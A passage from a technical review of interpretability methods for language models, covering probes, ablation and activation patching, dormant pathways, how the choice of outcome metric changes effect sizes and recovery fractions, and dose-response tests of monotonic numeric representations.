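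For the causal test, Cacioli trained a ridge probe to predict the logarithm from the 26 averages. Each average had 4,096 coordinates, and the probe's R² was 1.0 at every layer, as expected from the proof above. He recognised that he could not use this score to identify the layers that represent magnitude best. To check the probe's direction, he required the first principal component to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm, though similarity between neighbouring numbers could produce such a correlation by itself.

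He then added multiples of the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much the probability of an answer changed. In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, the average shift was 0.028, about four times the shift from random directions. In layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the shift was only 1.2 times that from random directions. The paper reports the layer 23 shift as 0.011 in the text and 0.001 in a table, and only the first figure fits the ratio. In Mistral, the shift fell from 0.011 in layer 13 to 0.001 in layer 22. These tests were exploratory. The preregistered version used ordinary numerals, which the models compared almost perfectly, and did not meet his criterion.

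The mismatch between layers may arise because the model has already copied the information it needs to another position by a late layer. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing activations at the digits of a number changed Mistral's sums mainly before layer 14, while after layer 20 only the last token of the prompt mattered. Position also mattered in Dai and Fan's experiments, where editing the count at the final token left the answer unchanged, but shifting it across the counted items in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models. Cacioli cautions that later layers may use magnitude in a way that one linear direction doesn't capture. A small effect in layer 23 is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the magnitude represented there.

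### The codes left out of the comparison

Cacioli's results are strong evidence that even spacing is not the main pattern in the distances between language models' representations of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The findings of AlQuabeh and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues did not conflict, so his results do not resolve a contradiction between them. He says Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, but they used only logarithmic targets.

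He also concedes that any smooth compression of magnitude would give similar correlations. His follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), found a better fit by adding a fixed amount to the logarithmic distance whenever two numbers differ in digit count. For numbers from 4 to 20, this improved the correlation in every layer he focused on, in all six models. The gain was small, for example from 0.921 to 0.940 in Llama's best layers.

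Between 70 and 130, the logarithmic rule alone reached a fit of at most 0.14 to 0.44, depending on the model, and adding the step for the extra digit raised this to between 0.32 and 0.68. A linear rule would hardly have done better than the logarithmic one, since the logarithm is almost straight over that range. The smooth logarithmic curve therefore describes the distances well across 1 to 1,000 but poorly around 100, where the extra digit has a larger effect on them than anything else.

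Cacioli did not include periodic codes in the comparison. He had planned to look for them only if the three rules fitted very badly, with an R² below 0.20 in most layers for some combination of model and domain, and that never happened. But a rule can explain 80 percent of the variation in distances and still leave a precise digit code in the remaining 20 percent. His numbers were also badly suited to finding one, because 16 of the 26 end in zero and a circle for the last digit would put all 16 at the same point.

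A fairer test would use every number from 0 to 999, hold some out, and measure how much each code improves the predictions once the others are included. More than one code may contribute. Kadlčík and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that a language model's activations for numbers combine a linear part with periodic ones, like a helix. Position along the helix's axis gives the size of a number, and position around it gives the remainder after division by the period. A model could use the first to decide which of two numbers is larger and the second to find the last digit of a sum.

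## Evidence for a causal claim

Component C's readout tracked birth year perfectly but had no effect on the model's answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden units that makes this easy to see. Suppose its input $x$ is a person's birth year minus 1900. The hidden units and the output are

$$h_1 = x,\quad h_2 = 0,\quad h_3 = x,\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

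We call this network P. For someone born in 1920, the hidden units have values 20, 0 and 20, and the answer is 20. Unit $h_1$ has a correlation of 1 with both birth year and the network's answers. But its output weight is 0, so changing $h_1$ never changes an answer.

Network Q has the same hidden units as P, but its output weights are 1, 2 and 0. Q gives the same answers as P for every person, but it uses $h_1$ and ignores $h_3$. Any statistic calculated from activations, birth years and answers has the same value in both networks, so no correlation or probe score can show whether a network uses $h_1$, however high the score or many the people tested. Setting $h_1$ to 0 does show it, because P still answers 20 and Q answers 0.

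We could read the weights of a model with three units, but in a large language model, an activation can affect the answer through so many paths that researchers usually intervene instead.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared the two kinds of evidence in five language models. They gave each model prompts containing a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one of them. They found attention heads that mattered for this task, then ranked the individual coordinates of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons, in two ways. The first ranking used information gain, which is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt is a retrieval or an arithmetic question. The second used ablation, measuring how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the neuron is set to zero. The two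 rankings had the same top neuron in one model. In three models the top neurons were different coordinates of the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

The gap between association and intervention may not explain all of this disagreement, because information gain concerns the type of prompt while ablation concerns the correct answer. Several neurons may also separate the two types of prompt perfectly and so tie for the highest information gain. The result for Qwen3-8B is clearer. The neuron whose ablation did the most damage was poor at detecting retrieval questions, with an AUROC of 0.665, compared with an average of 0.633 for random neurons from the same head and 1.000 for the whole head.

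### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims into the three levels of a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

| Level | Question about birth year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people born later have larger readouts? | Activations from ordinary runs |
| Intervention | If we set the readout to its usual value for people born in 1960, do the model's answers change, on average over a set of prompts? | Runs with edited activations |
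| Counterfactual | The model answered 1902 for Popper. What would it have answered in that same run if the readout had had its 1960 value? | An edited run, and an account of what stays the same |

An average effect can differ from the effect in a single run. If an edit shifts half of the answers twenty years later and half twenty years earlier, the average effect is zero even though every answer changed.

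Pearl's method for a counterfactual has three steps. We infer the background conditions behind the observed run (abduction), make the change (action), and work out the result under those background conditions (prediction). Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the action step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional.

This objection seems too strict for questions about the network's own activations. A researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same weights, but cannot give the same patient a different drug on the same day. The random choice of output tokens is the only hidden condition to infer. The objection is stronger for a question such as "What would the model have answered if it had represented Popper's birth year as 1960?" The model may store the year in several components, and patching one leaves the others at 1902,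 so answering the question requires knowing which components would have changed together.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For the claim that a model uses a birth-year readout $r$, it could be

$$E[\text{answer} \mid do(r = r_{1940})] - E[\text{answer} \mid do(r = r_{1920})],$$

where $r_{1940}$ is the average readout for people born in 1940, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets the value. An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. If the readout is $h_1$, this estimand is 0 years in network P and 20 years in network Q. Observations fit both networks, so they do not identify it, while a single intervention does.

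The table adapts their comparison between what researchers want from a method and what its evidence supports. The rows for probes and steering come from their worked examples. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. A circuit is a group of components that perform a task together.

| Method | What researchers want to conclude | What the evidence supports | Level of the evidence |
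|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with the concept | Someone can predict the concept from the activations | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | The learned directions match a unique set of concepts | These directions reconstruct the training activations sparsely | Association |
| Automatic descriptions of those directions | The direction stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the direction is active on new text | Association |
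| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating it changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Steering | The direction is a variable that the model uses | Adding the direction shifts the output | Intervention |

Joshi and colleagues place the three middle conclusions at the counterfactual level. They say elsewhere in the paper that uniqueness is a separate difficulty. Two circuits may each be enough to produce a behaviour, so showing that one works does not rule out the other.

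### Removing an activation and putting it back

Ablation tests whether a model's performance depends on a component, but the result depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a model is asked for people's birth years, and one component always outputs 5, which a later layer adds to the year it has calculated. Setting the component's output to zero makes every answer five years too early, although the component carries no information about anyone's birth. Replacing the output with its average leaves every answer unchanged. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that using the average also reduces the risk of giving later layers values that never occur in normal operation. Some risk remains because the average itself may never occur. For example, an output that is always −1 or 1 may have an average of 0.

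Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two components both supply the birth year and a later layer takes the larger value, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Kadem and Zheng point out that a component's importance in such cases depends on which other components are present. In 2019, Michel and colleagues ablated the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little, but this does not mean that the model would still work with all of those heads removed together.

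After ablating a component, researchers can restore its original activation. If they restore it at every token, they reproduce the original run, so full recovery is guaranteed. Restoring it at only some tokens shows where the model depends on the component's output. But this restores the whole activation at those tokens, so a successful repair doesn't show which part of its content mattered.

### Patching from another prompt

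Suppose a model is asked when someone was born, and patching in an activation from a prompt about another person changes its answer to that other person's birth year. The activation is then enough to change the answer, but it may not be necessary, since other components might have produced the same change.

The two people may also differ in nationality, profession and fame, and the patch carries all of those differences. A useful control patches in the activation from a third person who shares the target's birth year but otherwise differs from the target as much as the source does. If the model uses the activation only for birth year, this patch should not change the answer.

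*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows what researchers can miss by patching one component at a time. Suppose component A feeds component B, B normally copies A, and their outputs, $a$ and $b$, are both 0 in the original run. One hypothesis is that the model's output is $a + b$, and another is that it is $a + b + a(b-a)$.

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $a+b+a(b-a)$ |
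|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, and B recomputes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The extra term is zero whenever A keeps its original value or B copies A, so patching either component alone cannot reveal it. The same is true whenever $b$ is a linear function of $a$. The relation is less exact in real models. In 185 runs across three language models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches were always at least somewhat sensitive to such interactions. In 171 of those runs, however, an interaction of this form was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching as under single patching.

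Kadu and colleagues also tested a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave something to" with "Mary". S-Inhibition heads signal which name occurs twice, and Name Mover heads then copy the other name. The researchers measured a Name Mover head's effect by comparing the output when the head was held at its original value and at a replacement value, and they tested whether changing an S-Inhibition head altered that effect. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. This supports the usual practice of measuring these heads separately, but the comparison with control heads was unresolved and the researchers call the result exploratory.

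### The dormant pathway

Researchers often want to patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$h + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h\big)\,v.$$

In network P, let the target be a person born in 1920, with hidden units (20, 0, 20), and let the source be a person born in 1960, with hidden units (60, 0, 60). Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (40, 20, 20), so the answer becomes $2\times 20 + 20 = 60$, which changes the year from 1920 to 1960. Patching $h_3$ would give the same answer.

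Yet $h_3$ alone produces the answer in ordinary runs, because $h_1$ differs between the two people but has no path to the output, while $h_2$ has a path but is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call a unit like $h_2$ dormant. The patch takes the difference between the people from $h_1$ and puts half of it into $h_2$, where it affects the answer. If we instead copy both $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source, we get (60, 0, 20) and the answer stays at 20.

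Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2's circuit for names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the desired way. The direction was supposed to carry information about which name came first. They searched a feed-forward layer between the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads, and also the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had attributed no significant role to the feed-forward layer. They measured the effect as the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

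| Patched activation | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The part of the direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| The part that cannot | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward layer depended on its disconnected part, as in the small network. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream faithful to the model's computation and recommend patching there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and chooses its subspaces by their independence from one another rather than by the size of their effect.

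Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling the pattern an illusion, since they consider it an ordinary property of representations that spread over many units. They also consider the evidence from the feed-forward layer weak, because the patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the final choice.

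Wu and colleagues' main argument is that even $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in network P, fails the test for a dormant pathway. When they removed the part of $h_3$ that the output weights cancel, the remaining vector was (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it produced only 20 percent of the original effect. But the effect shrank because this vector is short. Scaling it to length one, as the formula above requires, restores the full effect. The corresponding part of the misleading direction also produces the full effect when scaled this way, because only one combination of units, $2h_2 + h_3$, affects the output. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network, though it can in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 coordinates.

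The dispute leaves open why a direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In network P this is exact:

| Direction patched | Change in the answer, in years |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | +40 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | −40 |
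| $(0, 0, 1)$ | +40 |
| Whole activation | +40 |

Within the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, one direction has an effect of 40 years only because the direction perpendicular to it has the opposite effect. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. For example, a learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

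By this standard, even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated effect, since 140.7 is more than 123.6. The direction may still be faithful, but the extra 17 points are not additional evidence for it. For the feed-forward layer, the opposing effects could in principle come from two real mechanisms that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect similar directions in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components.

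### Four tests on the same attention heads

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) combined ablation, probes, restoration and patching from another prompt. It studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. Each family had 25 prompts, and questions about facts served as a control.

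He first set each head's output to zero at every token and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A head was selective if this damage was larger for one family than for any other. He then combined the five most selective heads for each model and family. Of the 18 resulting sets, including the factual ones, 13 were cleanly selective, two also damaged other families, and three failed.

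Probes on these sets identified a prompt's family with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.91 in Qwen, 0.79 to 0.93 in Llama and 0.76 to 0.93 in Mistral. This is weak evidence about computation, because a prompt's wording already indicates its family. Accuracy at identifying the specific operation is more relevant, and it varied widely. One Llama head distinguished the types of digit question with 0.92 accuracy. In Mistral, the five comparison heads identified the family with 0.91 accuracy, but the leading head identified the type of comparison with only 0.04 accuracy.

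Qwen's heads for clock times looked especially promising. Ablating the top five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's original activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it alone, while restoring them at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. The model evidently needed this head while processing the prompt.

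Quirke then tested whether the head carried the operation itself. He patched its activation from a prompt that required adding hours to a time into a matching prompt that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where the source and target prompts required the same operation, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by more, 1.338. The log-probabilities of impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also rose. The patch had moved general information about the source prompt, with no sign that it had moved addition in particular. This is unsurprising because a head in the model's first layer can draw only on the tokens and their positions.

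Other heads whose output mattered at the prompt also failed to transfer an operation.

| Model and family | Heads | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Third-ranked | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Second-ranked | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Third-ranked | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | First-ranked | 1.02 | +0.001 |
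| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 |

In two further tests, on Mistral's heads for comparisons, the patch and the controls had similar effects. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls for only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and did not calculate confidence intervals for all of these results.

He also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separated addition from subtraction in problems such as $(a \pm b)\times c$. A probe could read the operation easily, but steering along the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. With 32 trials, the true rate could be as high as 11 percent. Steering one way hardly affected the output on this type of problem, so the failure that way is less informative. The test on $(a \pm b)+c$ also produced no successes.

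A failed transfer is weak evidence if the method could not have detected a successful one, so Quirke added two positive controls. In the first, he averaged activations from worked examples of a task and added the result to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same addition had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction in Qwen, but this control does not show that it can override an existing one, which the transfer tests required.

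For the second control, Quirke trained a very small transformer to add and subtract, using three random starting points. All three networks learned the task perfectly, but only one held the operation in a compact form in its residual stream. In that network, the intervention raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. The intervention can therefore override an instruction when a network stores the operation this way. However, Quirke's main tests were on single heads or small sets of heads in much larger models. Even if one of those heads carried the operation, the rest of the model would still have had the target's instruction to subtract, which could have kept the answer unchanged.

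## How the choice of outcome measure changes the size of an effect

To calculate the effect size of patching or ablating a component, researchers must first choose what to measure at the output. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe interventional evidence as supporting claims about a chosen output metric over a set of prompts. Researchers use several metrics, and the choice can change which of two heads has the larger effect, even on the same runs.

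### The usual measures

Suppose a model chooses between a right answer $c$ and a wrong answer $w$, with logits $\ell_c$ and $\ell_w$.

- The logit difference is $L = \ell_c - \ell_w$.
- The probability of the right answer is $p_c = e^{\ell_c} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, where the sum runs over every possible next token.
- The log-probability is $\log p_c$.
- Accuracy records only whether the right answer comes first.

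If we divide $p_c$ by $p_w$, the sums cancel and leave $e^L$. As Makelov and colleagues note, the logit difference is therefore the log-odds between the two answers. If no other token has any appreciable probability, then

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log p_c = -\log(1+e^{-L}).$$

Both functions increase with $L$, so all three continuous measures put any two outcomes in the same order. But both are curved. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises a probability of 50 percent by 38 percentage points, and a probability of 99 percent by less than one point.

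When there is a third plausible answer, the probability of one answer can fall even as its logit difference over another rises. Suppose steering with strength $\alpha$ gives the answers 1940, 1960 and 1980 logits of $0$, $\alpha$ and $2\alpha - 4$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 2 to 4, the logit difference between 1960 and 1940 rises from 0 to 2 to 4. The probability of 1960 goes from 0.50 to 0.79 and back to 0.50, because the logit of 1980 rises faster and reaches that of 1960. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that in a simplified language model, the probabilities of most tokens rise to a single peak and then fall as steering strength increases.

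### Two heads that change places

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the right and wrong answers on each of two prompts. Patching head A raises the logit difference by 2 on each prompt. Patching head B raises it by 5 on the first prompt and has no effect on the second.

| Gain in | A, prompt 1 | A, prompt 2 | A, mean | B, prompt 1 | B, prompt 2 | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
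| Probability | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.34 |

Head B has the larger mean effect on the logit difference, while head A has the larger mean effect on probability and log-probability. All three measures show a larger effect for B on the first prompt and for A on the second. The means disagree because converting logits to probability or log-probability shrinks B's advantage on the first prompt relative to A's on the second. The last three logits of B's effect on the first prompt raise the probability only from 0.88 to 0.99, whereas A's two-logit effect on the second raises it from 0.50 to 0.88.

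The comparison between the two heads would hold on every increasing measure if one head's sorted outcomes were at least as high as the other's at every rank. A's sorted logit differences are 2 and 2, while B's are 0 and 5, so neither head meets this condition.

### Recovery fractions

Researchers often report an effect as a fraction of the difference between two unpatched runs. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules, uses a typical version:

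$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{donor}} - L_{\text{base}}}.$$

The base run receives the patch, and the donor run supplies the activation. Replacing $L$ with $aL + b$ leaves $R$ unchanged, because $b$ cancels in each difference and $a$ cancels in the ratio. A curved transformation changes $R$. Suppose only two answers are plausible, and the logit difference is −5 in the base run, 5 in the donor run and 1 after patching.

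| Measure | Base | Patched | Donor | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −5 | 1 | 5 | 60% |
| Probability | 0.007 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 73% |
| Log-probability | −5.01 | −0.31 | −0.01 | 94% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A claim such as "this head explains 60 percent of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete without the measure used. For example, the 82 percent repair that Quirke reported for a head in Qwen is a share of the lost log-probability. At least for a single pair of prompts, all the continuous measures in the table would rank several heads in the same order.

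A recovery fraction can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports fractions of 0.20 and 3.48 for circuits that process two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. The fraction can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that suppress the answer, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda call unsolved.

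The measured effect also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3.6 and 0.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 100 percent. If we divide first, it recovers 90 and 500 percent, for an average of 295 percent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of discrepancy in GPT-2's circuit for names. The circuit's original evaluation averaged first and reported 87 percent. Dividing first gave substantially higher figures, and on a few individual prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent.

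Miller and colleagues took the spread between prompts as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute the most extreme values to the denominator of the recovery fraction. They measured how far this fraction was from 1 for circuits that choose between singular and plural verbs. The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, and on those prompts the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than on other prompts. Small denominators explain the outliers better than they explain the wide middle of Miller and colleagues' distribution, where half the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

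Some researchers drop prompts with small denominators. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) kept 229 of 256 pairs in one experiment after doing this. Dropping these prompts makes the average more stable, but the result then describes only prompts on which the two unpatched runs clearly differ.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and together add 4, so they do not interact in logits. The table shows their effects on probability from three starting points.

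| Starting logit difference | Gain from one head | Sum of the two separate gains | Gain from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The heads do the same thing on all three prompts, but someone who measured only probability would conclude that they reinforce each other on the first, act independently on the second and duplicate each other on the third.

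The memory experiments described earlier, in which recall falls faster in one condition than in another, have the same problem. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) drew four curves that could relate the quality of a memory to the probability of recall. Under two of them, memory quality also falls faster in the first condition. Under the third it falls equally fast in both, and under the fourth it falls faster in the second. If we know only that the curve increases, we can interpret only crossover interactions, in which the order of one factor's levels depends on the level of the other. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, because part of an S bends upwards and part bends downwards.

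A backup head can produce an interaction that no strictly increasing transformation of the outcome measure can remove. Suppose the logit difference is 3 with both heads intact, 3 without the backup head, 2 without the main head and 0 without either. Removing the backup head has no effect while the main head is intact, but lowers the logit difference by 2 once the main head is gone. A strictly increasing transformation keeps the two 3s equal and keeps 2 above 0, so it cannot make the two effects additive. Loftus counts such cases as crossovers because the two curves touch. When each factor has at least three levels, a failure of double cancellation, the condition for additive scales described earlier, also shows that no such transformation can remove the interaction.

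Loftus adds that his warning is unnecessary when the exact curve is known, because researchers can then convert their data and analyse the underlying quantity. When a model has two plausible answers, the curve from logit difference to probability is known exactly, but the logit difference may not be the right scale for the mechanism.

There is some evidence that it is for steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. They varied both the number of examples in the prompt, $N$, and the steering strength, $m$, and modelled the log-odds of an answer that matched the persona as

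$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The effects of the two interventions add in this formula, but the same increase in steering changes the probability a lot near even odds and little elsewhere. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. There could still be a small interaction despite this high correlation, and the pattern broke down at large steering strengths.

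### How the measure changed patching results

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of patching metrics. Meng and colleagues had earlier suggested that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, while processing the last token of the subject's name. In an experiment on such facts, Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers at every token, summed the effects over layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

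| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token looks over four times as important as the middle tokens by probability, but nearly equal to them by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the choice of measure even changes which of the two has the larger total.

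Their second experiment used GPT-2's circuit for names, which contains two heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Logit difference detected both opposing heads, but probability missed one. In the corrupted run, the right name had a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cutoff was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and probability missed both heads. They recommended logit difference and advised against probability.

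Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, but later papers share the concern and often report more than one measure. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses logits because they reveal components that demote an answer, and probabilities because logit scales differ between models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a difference in probabilities alongside the logit difference, partly because other tokens can absorb much of the probability. The choice doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly identical maps of important components in Llama-3.1-8B with two very different measures, one based on internal activations and the other on the whole output distribution. But this was a visual comparison on one task, and neither measure was a logit difference.

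### Reasons to prefer one measure

The best argument for logit difference comes from the architecture. The final residual stream is a sum of what the components wrote, and the model computes each logit by multiplying that sum by a fixed vector. If $x_k$ is the output of component $k$, including the initial token vector, and $u_c$ and $u_w$ are the vectors for the two answers, then, leaving aside the final normalisation and any constant terms,

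$$L = (u_c - u_w)\cdot\sum_k x_k = \sum_k (u_c-u_w)\cdot x_k.$$

Each component therefore makes its own direct contribution to $L$. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a component can easily add 1 to the logit difference but cannot easily add 0.20 to a probability, because the change in probability depends on what every other component has done. But only the direct contributions add up this way, because patching a head also changes the input to later heads, and their responses need not be additive.

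Even when effects are measured in logits, shares of variance add up to 100 percent only if the components' contributions are uncorrelated. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a transformer trained to predict a property of elliptic curves, reports that attention heads account for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits. We cannot infer from this that the feed-forward layers account for the rest.

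A patch that breaks the model can also score well on logit difference. If the base and donor runs have logit differences of −5 and 5, a patch that makes every token equally likely gives a difference of 0, which counts as 50 percent recovery. The probability of the right answer would be close to zero, which would show the damage. *Test, then Route* guards against such cases by also counting how often the answer flips, and it counts a flip only if the two candidate answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

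Probability is the better choice when the question is what users will see. If a model samples its answers, the mean probability of the right answer is the expected share of right answers, so head A in the earlier example improves the model's performance more than head B. If the model always gives its top answer, accuracy measures that share instead. A large change in logits may then leave the answer unchanged, as with the learned direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, which nearly halved the logit difference but rarely changed the chosen name.

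Probabilities also suit questions with many right answers, such as completing "17__" with any year after 1732. *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of the 67 endings above 32 and subtracts those of the other 33. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe a version that uses logits instead. Because the two sets differ in size, adding 1 to every logit raises this measure by 34, even though the model's probabilities don't change. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two total probabilities avoids this problem and keeps the result in log-odds.

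## Whether the output moves in order when the component is moved

A component can have a large effect on any of these measures without moving the answer in order. Changing component D's readout, for example, changed the birth year erratically. To test whether a higher readout makes the model give a later year, an experimenter has to try several values and look at the whole series of answers. This series is a dose-response curve, with the strength of the edit as the dose. Heinzerling and Inui recorded these curves for birth years and other numeric properties, and defined "monotonic representation", the property the curves are meant to test.

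### The definition of monotonic representation

Write $x_i$ for the activation at person $i$'s name and $q_i$ for that person's birth year. A model represents birth year linearly if there is one direction $u$ such that

$$x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij}\,u, \quad \alpha_{ij} > 0, \quad\text{whenever } q_i > q_j.$$

The representation is monotonic if, in addition, $\alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij}$ for any three people with $q_h > q_i > q_j$.

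The paper's looser wording would let $u$ differ from pair to pair, but then any two distinct activations would satisfy the condition. With a single $u$, the condition on three people follows from the condition on two. Since $x_h - x_j$ is the sum of $x_h - x_i$ and $x_i - x_j$, $\alpha_{hj} = \alpha_{hi} + \alpha_{ij}$, which is greater than $\alpha_{ij}$.

This definition requires much more than order. Suppose people born in 1900, 1920 and 1940 have activations (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 1). The first coordinate keeps their order. But the first two activations differ by (1, 3) and the last two by (1, −2), which aren't multiples of one direction, so the representation isn't monotonic. To satisfy the definition, the activations of people born in different years must differ only in their position along $u$. Popper's and Turing's activations presumably also reflect their different professions and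 nationalities, so no real model is likely to satisfy the definition exactly. Heinzerling and Inui's regressions generally needed two to six dimensions to reach 95 percent of their best R².

The definition doesn't require even spacing, and a model could satisfy it without using $u$ to produce its answers. The experiment therefore tests a different claim, that answers rise as an experimenter moves an activation along $u$.

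### Eighty strengths for each person

Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares to find directions that follow the number the model gave, right or wrong, for each of 1,000 well-known people or places. For each of 100 others, they added $\alpha u$ to the model's activations, where $u$ is one of these directions and $\alpha$ took 80 values. They made the edit in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name, to keep later layers from undoing it. Their summary statistic is the Spearman correlation between $\alpha$ and the model's answer.

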